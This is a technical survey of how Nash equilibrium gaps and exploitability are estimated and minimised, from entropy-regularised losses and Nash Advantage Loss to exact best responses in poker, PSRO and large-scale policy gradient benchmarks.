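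| How the payoffs are obtained | Payoffs needed per estimate of ℓ | Limit on the size of an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 100 billion | 25 |
| Sample the other players' actions | 200 | 25 |
| Sample every player's action | 20 | 2,500 |

Sampling all the players takes a tenth of the computation of sampling only the other players, but the estimates can be a hundred times larger, and many more of them may be needed.

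### An entropy bonus for equilibria at the edge

Because the centred gradient ignores the edge of the simplex, ℓ is positive at equilibria such as "both keep left". Gemp and colleagues correct this by adding an entropy bonus to each player's payoff:

uᵢ(x) + τS(xᵢ), where S(xᵢ) = −Σ xᵢ(a) ln xᵢ(a).

The entropy S is 0 for a pure strategy and peaks at ln m when the player chooses uniformly among m actions. The temperature τ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. As an action's probability approaches zero, the marginal bonus for using it grows without limit, so every equilibrium of the altered game uses every action. The bonus depends only on the player's own strategy, which is known, so we can compute its derivative exactly and still estimate the altered loss, ℓ_τ, without bias.

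Its zeros are the logit equilibria of the original game, in which

xᵢ(a) is proportional to exp(uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)/τ).

These are the best-known kind of quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to model players who choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. At a low temperature, the mistakes are rare.

The drivers' game has three logit equilibria at temperature τ = 0.1. In one, each driver keeps left with probability 0.99995. In another, each keeps right with that probability, and in the third, each tosses a coin. Once τ reaches 0.5, only the coin-toss equilibrium remains.

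Lowering the temperature has a cost too. If both drivers keep left with the same probability p, the altered loss is

ℓ_τ = (2p − 1 − τ ln(p/(1 − p)))².

With τ = 0.1, this slopes towards the equilibrium at 0.99995 only when p is above about 0.947. If the drivers start at 0.75 or 0.9, descent with small steps takes them to the coin toss. With τ = 0.01, they have to start above 0.995 to reach the equilibrium near 1. Lowering the temperature therefore moves the zero closer to the pure equilibrium but makes it harder to find.

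### From the loss to a bound on the gains

A small ℓ_τ guarantees that nobody can gain much in the original game:

maximum gain ≤ τ ln(m₁m₂⋯mₙ) + √(2n · ℓ_τ(x)).

The proof is short.

1. Switching to a best response in the original game can lower a player's entropy by at most ln mᵢ. Player i's gain is therefore at most its gain in the altered game plus τ ln mᵢ.
2. The altered payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, so no deviation gains more than the gradient predicts. Two strategies are at most √2 apart, so the altered gain is at most √2 times the length of the centred gradient.
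3. Adding these bounds over the players gives τ ln(m₁⋯mₙ) plus √2 times the sum of n lengths. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √n times the square root of ℓ_τ.

The bound also covers NashConv, because the proof adds up the players' gains. For the maximum gain alone, stopping after step 2 gives a smaller bound, τ ln m + √(2ℓ_τ), where m is the largest number of actions any player has. With ten players, ten actions each and τ = 0.01, the temperature term is 0.23 in the bound on the sum and 0.023 in the bound on the maximum.

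The bound can be very loose. At the drivers' logit equilibrium near "both keep left" with τ = 0.1, the loss is zero and the temperature term is 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14, but each driver could gain only about 0.00005.

Sampling loosens the bound further. The error in an estimate of ℓ_τ from T sample pairs shrinks like T^(−1/2), but the bound depends on the square root of ℓ_τ, so when ℓ_τ is near zero, the bound's error shrinks only like T^(−1/4). Halving that error can take 16 times as many samples. An unbiased loss is therefore most useful during a search, where errors tend to average out over many quick steps. A pooled estimate of the gap, though biased, may need far fewer samples to measure the final profile.

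### Searching with the unbiased loss

Gemp and colleagues minimised the loss with stochastic gradient descent, which takes many steps along noisy estimates of the gradient. They compared it with regret matching, follow-the-regularised-leader (a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights) and ADIDAS, an earlier sampling-based solver, on four games:

- a modified version of Shapley's game, with two players and three actions each
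- a game from the GAMUT collection, with six players and five actions each
- a Blotto game with four players and 66 actions each
- a Blotto game with three players and 286 actions each

Each of the Blotto tables has over 70 million entries when written out in full. Descent was competitive overall and did especially well on Shapley's game, where the loss curves upwards in every direction around the equilibrium. On the Blotto games it reached a low maximum gain and then stalled, which Gemp and colleagues attribute to saddle points. The lack of an entropy bonus in these runs may also have contributed to the stall, because without one, an equilibrium that leaves an action unused is generally not a zero of the loss.

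To see how common such saddles are, they sampled six deterministic policies per player in several well-known sequential games and treated the choice among those policies as a normal-form game. Stationary points with a higher maximum gain tended to have more downhill directions. This suggests that, at least in games like these, a search is more likely to slow down at a poor profile than to get trapped there.

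Stochastic gradient descent is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point. For a global guarantee, Gemp and colleagues used bandit algorithms, which divide the whole strategy space into cells, sample the loss in each, and subdivide the most promising ones. If every logit equilibrium is isolated in a suitable sense, the maximum gain approaches the temperature term with high probability, at a rate of roughly T^(−1/(M+4)), where M is the total number of actions of all the players. The rate is T^(−1/8) for the two drivers and T^(−1/104) for ten players with ten actions each, so halving the remaining error in the larger game would take about 2¹⁰⁴ times as many samples. A different bandit algorithm has a rate of about T^(−1/4), but only after a number of steps exponential in the size of the game.

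The bandit method was tested on an artificial game with seven players and two actions each. The search covered only equilibria in which all seven players use the same strategy, so a single probability describes the whole profile. The game appears to have five such equilibria. The loss without the entropy bonus captured four of them and missed a pure one, which the loss with the bonus recovered.

### Nash Advantage Loss

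Multiplying two noisy vectors produces a very noisy number. *Reducing Variance of Stochastic Optimization for Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative, Nash Advantage Loss (NAL), which needs only one such vector. Common optimisers need an unbiased gradient but don't use the value of the loss, as Nanjing University's *Research Update (XVI)* (2025) explains.

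Let hᵢ be the gradient of player i's payoff, including the entropy bonus, with respect to its own probabilities. In the form given by Zhuang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games*, the loss amounts to

NAL(x) = Σ stop[(hᵢ · x̂ᵢ)**1** − hᵢ] · xᵢ.

Here x̂ᵢ is any reference strategy for player i, and **1** is a vector of ones. The instruction "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it differentiates, even though the bracket depends on x. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is then the bracket itself:

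(hᵢ · x̂ᵢ)**1** − hᵢ.

The part with **1** adds the same number to every action's entry, which doesn't change the direction in which the probabilities move, because they must sum to 1. The remaining part is −hᵢ, so descending on NAL moves each player's strategy in the direction that raises its own regularised payoff. The gradient of NashConv also includes the effect of a player's strategy on the others' gains, but NAL has no such term.

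By the same formula, and because xᵢ sums to 1, each player's term in the loss is hᵢ · (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ). If the reference is the current strategy, this term is zero at every profile, including those that are not equilibria. Without the entropy bonus, the loss equals the Nikaido-Isoda function ψ(x, x̂), the sum of what each player would gain by switching alone to their reference strategy. It would equal NashConv only if the references were best responses. The table gives the loss in the drivers' game with τ = 0 and a fair coin as each driver's reference.

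| Profile | NashConv | NAL |
|---|---|---|
| Both always keep left | 0 | −1 |
| Both toss a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep left with probability 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| One always keeps left, the other right | 2 | 1 |

A falling NAL curve is therefore not evidence that the players are approaching an equilibrium. One has to measure the gap separately.

The constant that NAL subtracts affects the noise. Suppose a player has two actions that both earn 10, samples each with probability one half, and doubles the payoff it sees to compensate. The estimated payoff list is (20, 0) or (0, 20). These average to the correct list, (10, 10), but each one makes one action look better than the other. If the player subtracts a baseline of 10 from the observed payoff before doubling it, the estimate is always (0, 0), which correctly shows that neither action is better.

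Meng and colleagues report that minimising NAL converges significantly faster than the other algorithms they tested, and that the variance of the estimated loss is several orders of magnitude lower than for the earlier unbiased loss. Nanjing University puts the reduction in variance at up to six orders of magnitude in some large games, and says the tests included Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice. The faster convergence is the more meaningful result, because the value of NAL can be zero everywhere, and low variance in that value would not by itself show that the loss is useful.

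### What still guarantees convergence

If every player's NAL gradient is zero up to a constant, the profile is a logit equilibrium, and no player can gain more than τ ln m by deviating in the original game. The method can settle only at such profiles, and whether it settles at all depends on the game.

The theorem that stochastic gradient descent approaches a stationary point applies to ℓ_τ, which is an ordinary function. It doesn't apply to NAL, because the players' payoff gradients are generally not the gradient of any single function. In matching pennies without the entropy bonus, the row player moves towards the side the column player favours, while the column player moves away from the side the row player favours. They circle the equilibrium if their steps are very small and spiral outwards if the steps are larger.

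The bonus adds an inward pull, but near the equilibrium of matching pennies, projected steps of size η spiral inwards only if η is below τ/(1 + τ²), which is about 0.099 for τ = 0.1. A lower temperature therefore leaves less bias but requires smaller steps. In every two-player zero-sum game, players using exact gradients and small enough steps converge to the unique equilibrium of the altered game. With noisy gradients, the steps must also shrink over time, or the players will keep fluctuating around it. Reaching an equilibrium of the original game also requires lowering the temperature or repeatedly changing the reference, as Yu and colleagues do.

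In potential games, the players' regularised gradients all come from one function, the potential plus the entropy bonuses, so small steps climb that function towards a stationary point. For the drivers starting at 0.75 with τ = 0.1, NAL leads to the equilibrium in which both nearly always keep left, whereas descent on ℓ_τ from the same start leads to the coin toss. In matching pennies with τ = 0, descent on ℓ does better, because ℓ is a simple bowl with its minimum at the equilibrium. NAL has no general convergence guarantee for games that are neither zero-sum nor potential games, and the evidence there is experimental.

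### Security games with too many actions to list

Zhuang and colleagues applied NAL to a game on a city's road network. An attacker chooses a route from a starting point to a target, and each member of a defending team chooses a road to guard. The attacker earns the target's value if the route avoids every guarded road and loses the same amount otherwise. The defenders act as one player and receive the opposite payoff, so the game is zero-sum. With 100 roads and four defenders, the team has 100 million actions, and the number of routes can also grow exponentially.

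Because a network cannot output a probability for each of so many actions, Zhuang and colleagues have it build an action in steps. For the attacker, the network takes the route so far and returns probabilities for the next junction. The probability of the whole route is the product of the probabilities of the junctions chosen at each step. They prove that NAL computed from these products is equivalent to the original loss. To discourage the network from settling too early on a few actions, they also remove a high-probability action after sampling it and draw again from the rest.

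The paper reports that its method outperforms established baselines on games with small and large action spaces, as measured by the duality gap. The method is designed to avoid computing best responses during training because finding one in these games is NP-hard. But the duality gap is defined by best responses, so computing it on a large network is as hard as training with best responses would have been.

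### When the payoff table is itself an estimate

Another approach is to estimate the payoff table and then solve it as if it were exact. If every entry is within δ of its true value, a player's expected payoff is also off by at most δ, because it is a weighted average of entries. The same bound holds for the payoff of a best response. Each deviation gain is the difference between these two payoffs, so its error is at most 2δ. The maximum and average gains are then off by at most 2δ, and NashConv for n players by at most 2nδ.

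In particular, an exact equilibrium of the estimated table is a 2δ-Nash equilibrium of the true game. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) credits this result to Tuyls and colleagues. The factor of 2 is necessary. If two actions truly earn 0 and 2δ but the table lists both as δ, a player can choose the worse one in an equilibrium of the table.

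As the same example shows, any equilibrium of the estimated table has a gap of exactly zero on that table, however inaccurate the table is. Sampling noise makes the estimated gap too high for a profile chosen independently of the data and too low for one fitted to the data. Finding out how much a player could really gain requires fresh samples or a bound on the errors.

Estimating every entry accurately can take many simulations. Suppose two players have 21 strategies each, and their simulated payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard concentration bound, guarantees an error of at most 0.01 in every entry with 95% confidence only after about 52,000 simulations of each of the 441 strategy pairs, or 23 million in all.

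Lanier and colleagues study games between an attacker and a defender of a computer network, where each entry takes many runs of a simulator. They observe that most entries may not need to be accurate. The row player's gain compares payoffs against the strategy that the column player actually uses. If eᵢⱼ is the error in the row player's payoff for actions i and j, and the column player uses action j with probability qⱼ, then at an equilibrium of the estimated table the row player's true gain is at most

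2 × maxᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢⱼ| qⱼ.

Errors in columns the opponent never uses do not count. A sharper version also takes into account the direction of each error, because an error can widen the equilibrium's gap only if it understates what a deviation earns or overstates what the current strategy earns.

If the row and column players have r and c strategies, and the equilibrium uses s and t of them respectively, then rt + cs − st entries matter. In a 21 × 21 game where each side uses two strategies, 80 of the 441 entries matter. In Lanier and colleagues' Blotto game, each side uses twelve, so 360 entries matter, which leaves only 81 that can be skipped.

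Their method simulates the entries that the equilibrium seems to depend on and that a learned model is least certain about, and uses the model to predict the rest. It also simulates a few entries at random, because the model's uncertainty estimates can't reveal its errors about strategies that look alike but behave differently. They tested the method inside a procedure that starts with a few strategies per player and adds a best response for each player in every round. The table shows the average maximum gain after twelve rounds. Minimum-regret-first search is an older rule for choosing which entries to simulate.

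| How entries are chosen | Simulator runs | Synthetic game with small supports | Blotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier and colleagues' method | 256 | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 256 | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Uniformly at random | 256 | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry | 784 | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The difference between 0.024 and 0.036 is not statistically significant, so in the first game the method matched full simulation with a third of the budget. In Blotto, full simulation was clearly better, as expected from the number of relevant entries. On two network-defence simulators, the method had the lowest maximum gain at the smallest budgets.

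Across 240 further runs, the standard 2δ bound overestimated the true maximum gain by a median factor of 11.4, and the sharper bound by 2.3. Computing either bound requires knowing the errors, and hence the true table. Lanier and colleagues offer a certificate that can be computed without the true table, once every pair of strategies that the equilibrium uses has been simulated. It sets all unsimulated entries to the highest possible payoff, computes the players' gains, and adds a margin for simulation noise. This can't understate the gain from a deviation through a missing entry, but it may greatly overstate the gain when many entries are missing.

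### A gap loss that tolerates errors in the payoffs

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where payoffs are estimated from past records and no new samples can be collected. It studies which AI systems people prefer for a given prompt or task, using a zero-sum game in which two players each pick a system. A player's payoff is the share of people who prefer its system minus the share who prefer the other. The equilibrium is a mixture of systems that no alternative beats on average, and it exists even if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The records are incomplete because each person compared only a few systems.

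Using a trained model's predictions of the missing preferences as the payoffs carries any error in the model into the game. Ma and colleagues therefore correct the predictions using the comparisons that did take place. For each recorded comparison, they subtract the model's prediction from the observed result, divide the difference by the estimated probability that this comparison would be made, and add the quotient to the prediction.

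Suppose the true payoff for a pair is 0.3 and the model predicts 0.4. The comparison is made with probability 0.5, but the estimate of that probability is 0.55. The corrected payoff averages 0.4 + (0.5/0.55) × (0.3 − 0.4), about 0.309. The error falls from 0.1 to 0.009 because it is now the product of the model's error and the relative error in the probability.

A network then learns to output an equilibrium strategy for any prompt by minimising a regularised gap computed from the corrected payoffs. Ma and colleagues prove that this loss is "orthogonal", meaning that small errors in the preference model and the probabilities do not change its gradient to first order. If both errors are of size r, they add a term of order r⁴ to the regularised gap, compared with r² for the uncorrected method.

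The measured benefit on real benchmarks was smaller than one might expect from those rates. The score was how much a strategy could lose on average to the best opposing choice, where 1 means losing every comparison. With ten language models and 8,742 prompts, the corrected method scored 0.380 and the uncorrected one 0.398. With five driving agents in 256 settings, the scores were 0.066 and 0.068, a difference well within the reported variation. A score of 0.380 is far from equilibrium, because an opponent who knew the true preferences could win by 38 percentage points on average. Correcting the payoffs removed little of that loss, so most of it must come from other sources, such as the network's limited ability to predict preferences from the prompt.

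## Using the gap to judge trained agents

Poker programs and many other trained agents play games that unfold over several moves, often with hidden information. In the normal form of such a game, a pure strategy is a complete plan with an action for every situation the player might face. The deviation gain means the same as before, but there can be too many plans to find a best response by comparing them one at a time. Leduc poker, for example, has only 288 distinct decision points but more than 10⁸⁶ pure strategies, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017).

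### Finding an exact best response

One can instead compute an exact best response by fixing the opponent's strategy and working backwards through the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of deals and moves.

Suppose the responder in three-card Kuhn poker holds the queen and moves first. Both players have put in 1 chip, and a bet adds 1 more. If the responder passes, the opponent always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack.

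1. After a pass and a bet, the opponent holds the king with probability 2/3. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, an average of −2/3. Folding loses 1, so the responder should call.
2. The opponent bets three-quarters of the time. When it doesn't, it has the jack and the responder wins 1. Passing is therefore worth 0.75 × (−2/3) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.25.
3. If the opponent would call a bet with the king and fold the jack, betting first is worth −0.5. The best response with the queen is to pass and then call.

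The responder must choose the same action whether the opponent holds the king or the jack, because it can't see which. The calculation therefore has to weigh all the hidden possibilities together at each decision. Doing this for each player gives two best-response payoffs, which add up to NashConv in a zero-sum game.

One pass is cheap in Kuhn poker, but two-player limit Texas hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. At three billion states per second, visiting each state once would take ten years. In 2011, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to about a day on 72 processors with four changes:

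- They followed only the public events, meaning the bets and the shared cards, and handled all of a player's possible hands at once. This avoids looking up the opponent's strategy again for each of up to 1,326 hands, and they estimate that it made the calculation about 110 times faster.
- At the end of each hand, they sorted the possible holdings by strength instead of comparing every pair, which was 7.7 times faster.
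- They treated deals that differ only by an exchange of suits as one deal, which made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the strategy being measured also treats those deals alike.
- They split the tree into 24,570 independent parts of about 4.5 minutes each, or 76 processor-days in total.

The answer is exact apart from rounding error.

### What exact measurement revealed about poker programs

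Until then, researchers had compared hold'em programs mainly by playing them against each other. Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, as the average gain over the two seats in milliblinds per game. For scale, a program that always folds has an exploitability of 750, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50. The table shows five of the programs and their results against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program in the competition.

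| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Hyperborean lost narrowly to Rockhopper, although a perfectly informed opponent could win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from Hyperborean. PULPO won the event that rewarded total winnings, despite its high exploitability. Its designers had given up some worst-case safety to win more from weak opponents.

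Most of the programs came from solving a smaller "abstract" game, which groups similar hands together, and then using the solution in real hold'em. Training pushes the gap in the abstract game towards zero. When Johanson and colleagues measured the same strategies in the full game, exploitability fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, even as the gap in the abstract game kept shrinking. They call this a form of overfitting. Changing the abstract game to pay winners 7% extra could even lower exploitability in real hold'em, in one case from 267 to 261. More detailed abstractions consistently lowered exploitability, although earlier work on a toy game had found cases where added detail made strategies much worse. The gap in a simplified game is therefore weak evidence about the gap in the real one.

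Bowling and colleagues later solved the full game to a very small gap with CFR⁺, which applies regret matching⁺ at every decision point. To decide how small was small enough, they asked what an opponent could detect. They imagined someone who plays a perfect best response for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, which comes to about 61 million hands. Luck changes the result of a single hand by a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of

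5/√(61,000,000) ≈ 0.00064 big blinds.

Multiplying by 1.64, for 95% confidence, gives about 0.001 big blinds, or 1 milliblind, per game. If a strategy is less exploitable than that, even an opponent playing the best response to it has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. Bowling and colleagues call a game "essentially solved" once a strategy's exploitability is this low.

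The last iterate of their program, Cepheus, reached an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds per game after 1,579 iterations, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years. They also computed an average strategy, but discarded it because it was more exploitable. The gains in the two seats also bound the value of the game, which lies between 87.7 and 89.7 milliblinds per game in the dealer's favour. The width of that interval is the duality gap, which is about twice the exploitability.

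By the same formula, a perfect opponent of the 2010 Hyperborean program would have a 95% chance of being ahead after about 3,700 hands, less than two days at the imagined pace. The threshold of 1 milliblind applies only to this game. In a game where luck mattered less, an opponent could detect smaller weaknesses, so the threshold would have to be lower.

Cepheus also made it possible to test older programs against a nearly perfect opponent. The 2009 version of Hyperborean is more exploitable than the 2008 program Polaris (441 milliblinds per game versus 235), but it lost slightly less to Cepheus (19 versus 22). An equilibrium strategy isn't adapted to any opponent's mistakes, so a program can have serious weaknesses and still lose little to it. Measuring the most a program can lose requires a best response.

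### Learning the best response

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to calculate an agent's exploitability exactly. An alternative is to train an opponent to beat the agent. If the agent's strategy stays fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which a single learner tries to maximise its reward. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, do this with a neural network and a tree search. The search uses the agent's strategy and actions to infer which hidden cards are likely, without access to the cards themselves.

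The sum of the learned opponents' payoffs in the two seats approximates NashConv. Like a training loss computed from learned responses, this sum is a lower bound on the true NashConv, apart from sampling noise. It can be negative if the learned opponents lose to the agent.

Timbers and colleagues tested the method in a version of no-limit hold'em with four betting options, using simple strategies whose NashConv they could calculate. They compared the method with local best response, an older technique that searches a few moves ahead and evaluates positions with a hand-written poker rule. The figures are in big blinds per game.

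| Agent | True NashConv | Learned response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts uniformly at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned response found only 69% of what an opponent could win from the agent that always calls. Local best response found nearly all of it, because its hand-made rule matches what that agent does, but it found only 65% of the random agent's NashConv. The size of the error depends on the agent, so it can reverse a ranking. For example, an agent with a true NashConv of 2 is safer than the one that always calls, but it would look worse if the learned response found all its weaknesses, because it would score 2 and the agent that always calls would score 1.61. Testing each agent against several kinds of opponent reduces the problem. Each result is a lower bound on the agent's NashConv,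 so the largest is the best estimate.

Timbers and colleagues note that local best response sometimes wins more when it may only fold or call than when it may also bet. This is another sign that its search is incomplete, because extra options can never lower the payoff of an exact best response, which need not use them.

In small games, the learner's result can be checked against the exact NashConv. In Leduc poker, the random agent's NashConv is 4.74. A version of the learner that stored its values in a table found 4.72 of this, and the neural-network version found 4.07. A learner that does well in a small game may still do poorly in a large one.

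A learned opponent that wins heavily therefore proves that an agent is exploitable, but one that wins nothing may just have learned poorly. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a profile that passes such a test is called a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, meaning that "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

### Growing a game out of trained policies

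The same learned responses can drive the search for an equilibrium. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in the paper that named NashConv, build a small normal-form game whose actions are whole trained policies. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing its moves, usually a neural network. Each round has four steps:

1. Simulate games between every combination of the players' policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
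2. Choose a mixture of policies for each player, for example a Nash equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new policy for each player as a best response to the others' mixtures.
4. Add the new policies to the table.

A player plays a mixture by drawing one policy at the start of a game and following it to the end. The method is called double oracle if the best responses are exact and the mixtures are equilibria.

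The gap inside the payoff table differs from the gap in the full game. Suppose each player in rock-paper-scissors starts with only Rock. The payoff table has one cell, so both players are in equilibrium and the gap is zero. In the full game, each player could gain 1 by switching to Paper, so NashConv is 2. The next payoff table contains Rock and Paper, and its only equilibrium is for both players to choose Paper, which Scissors beats. The table below shows NashConv at each step until all three actions are available.

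| Available actions | NashConv of the equilibrium, inside the table | The same profile, in the full game | Lowest full-game NashConv of any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rock, Paper | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the middle column can also rise. Bighashdel and colleagues describe a worst case in which the full-game gap of successive equilibria increases until the last round.

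Training the new policies provides a stopping rule. In step 3, each player looks for a best response in the full game, so the amount by which the new policy improves on the player's current mixture estimates that player's deviation gain. The sum of these improvements estimates NashConv in the full game, and one can stop when it falls below a chosen threshold. If the best responses are exact, the sum equals NashConv, and when no player can improve, the current mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game.

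With learned responses, the rule uses only a lower bound on NashConv, so it can stop the process too early. If the learner in the second round fails to discover Scissors, it finds no improvement and the process stops at Paper against Paper, where the true NashConv is 2. Training a different kind of opponent against the final mixtures is a useful extra test, since the same learner may fail in the same way again.

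The last column matters when comparing versions of PSRO. With only Rock and Paper, each player can choose Rock with probability 1/3 and Paper with probability 2/3. Neither can then gain more than 1/3 by deviating, so NashConv is 2/3, compared with 2 at the equilibrium of the table. Bighashdel and colleagues report Wang and Wellman's argument that this best available mixture is the fairer way to score a collection of policies. Its gap never rises as the collection grows, and the score doesn't depend on which mixture the algorithm trained against. But finding the mixture requires best responses in the full game, which usually takes a lot of computation.

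### Seven thousand training runs

For a long time, researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, had no exact measurements of exploitability in large games. Most of the earlier papers surveyed in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) calculated exact exploitability only in Leduc poker or similarly small games. An agent can revisit every situation in such a game many times and learn a precise response to each, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen.

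Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability, meaning the average gain, for five larger games. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to use an occupied cell loses the turn. The five games have 6 million to 27 million decision points each, compared with fewer than 25,000 in the largest game for which the earlier papers reported exact figures.

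The programs represent each strategy by the probabilities of a player's own action sequences, which Rudolph and colleagues say is about a thousand times more compact than the game tree. A calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the machine and the game. OpenSpiel's general-purpose code ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

The researchers then compared seven learning algorithms. PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD) are generic policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a network's action probabilities to make successful actions more likely. The other four were PSRO, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), ESCHER (based on counterfactual regret minimisation) and R-NaD (a less standard policy gradient method). Many researchers had believed that generic methods fail in games with hidden information because the players keep adapting to each other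 and their strategies cycle.

The experiment used 50 settings for each algorithm and game, with three random seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. The five best settings for each algorithm and game were then trained again with ten new seeds, which added 1,750 runs. Reporting only the new runs would remove the advantage of settings that got lucky in the first stage. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and together they took more than 345,000 processor-hours.

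The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in a few cases, while ESCHER was never competitive. On phantom tic-tac-toe, where 1 is the worst possible score, the median exploitability across PSRO's 50 settings was 0.99. The best strategies also played each other directly, with a win counting 1 and a loss −1.

| Opponent | Average score of the generic methods, range over the five games |
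|---|---|
| NFSP | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| ESCHER | 0.18 to 0.52 |
| PSRO | 0.27 to 0.49 |

The three generic methods never beat one another by more than 0.03.

PSRO did better on the ordinary version of dark Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. The first player has a plan that always wins, which probably explains this result. Every strategy of the second player is therefore equally good in the worst case, and a single well-trained policy for the first player is enough to reach equilibrium. This also makes the game a poor test of whether an algorithm can learn a mixed strategy.

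Generic methods had looked weak before, perhaps partly because of their settings. The best average results came with an entropy bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to 0.01 or less.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one version of each rival approach, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. The winning neural methods were also far from equilibrium. On phantom tic-tac-toe, MMD reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14. That is hundreds of times the 0.0004 reached after 512 iterations by discounted CFR, a solver that stores a table covering the whole game.

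### A lower gap with lower winnings

In two-player zero-sum games, a low gap limits what any opponent can win, but it doesn't show how much the agent will win from ordinary opponents. Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO, a parallel version of it, and NFSP on Leduc poker. Both versions of PSRO reduced NashConv faster at first, but NFSP eventually reached a lower value. Both versions of PSRO still earned more than NFSP against a set of fixed opponents made up of a random player and two strategies from counterfactual regret minimisation.

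Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP learns more accurate probabilities for situations deep in the game, which lowers its gap, while PSRO trains its policies specifically to find flaws in other policies. They also varied how much the parallel version explored its less successful policies, and found that a rate of 0.4 gave the lowest NashConv but 0.1 gave the highest winnings.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the two goals conflict. The equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability and breaks even on average against everyone, including an opponent who always chooses Rock. A player who chooses Paper with probability 0.6, and Rock and Scissors with probability 0.2 each, wins 0.4 on average against that opponent but would lose 0.4 on average to one who always chooses Scissors. Which strategy is better therefore depends on the opponents the player is likely to face.

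The measure can also fail to separate agents of very different strength. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest looking at how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. Their learned opponents found ways to beat an AlphaZero agent that the team had trained, so its worst-case performance was poor, though few people would call it a weak player.

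### Other games and other kinds of failure

In games with more than two players or shared interests, even the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. Strategies from different equilibria can fail when paired, as when one driver always keeps left and the other always keeps right. Testing each strategy only with its original partner would miss this.

Lanctot and colleagues measured a similar effect in laser tag, a simulated game in which two agents score by hitting each other with beams of light. They trained pairs of agents with different random seeds and then matched agents from different pairs. On the smallest map, the combined score fell by 34%, from 30.4 to 20.0. On the largest, it fell by 72%, from 20.2 to 5.7. In a game of collecting apples, where agents have little need to adapt to one another, it fell by only 0.3%. They didn't check whether the original pairs were in equilibrium, so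 the drop may not come from matching agents from different equilibria, but a gap computed for each original pair can't reveal it in any case. The parallel version of PSRO, which trains against mixtures of policies, reduced the losses to between 5% and 15%.

Because the gap counts only solo deviations, it can also be zero when two players could gain at a third's expense by switching together. Suppose players 1 and 2 each choose A or B, and player 3 makes no choice and loses the total they earn. Players 1 and 2 earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. When both choose A, either player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0, so NashConv is zero. If they switch together, each earns 2 and player 3's loss rises from 2 to 4.

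The gap can also rank agents badly because it doesn't measure how high their payoffs are. If both drivers keep left with probability 0.95, NashConv is 0.09 and each has an expected payoff of 0.905. Ranking by the gap alone would place them below the coin toss, which gives each driver an expected payoff of only 0.5.

### Worst-case safety as one measure among several

A defender of the gap can accept all of this and still argue that worst-case safety is a goal of its own. Tournament results depend on who entered, and when strategies beat each other in a cycle, adding or removing an entrant can change the ranking. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability bounds an agent's losses to every opponent, including those nobody has met or trained yet. This matters most for an agent that plays the same strategy for a long time against people who can study it.

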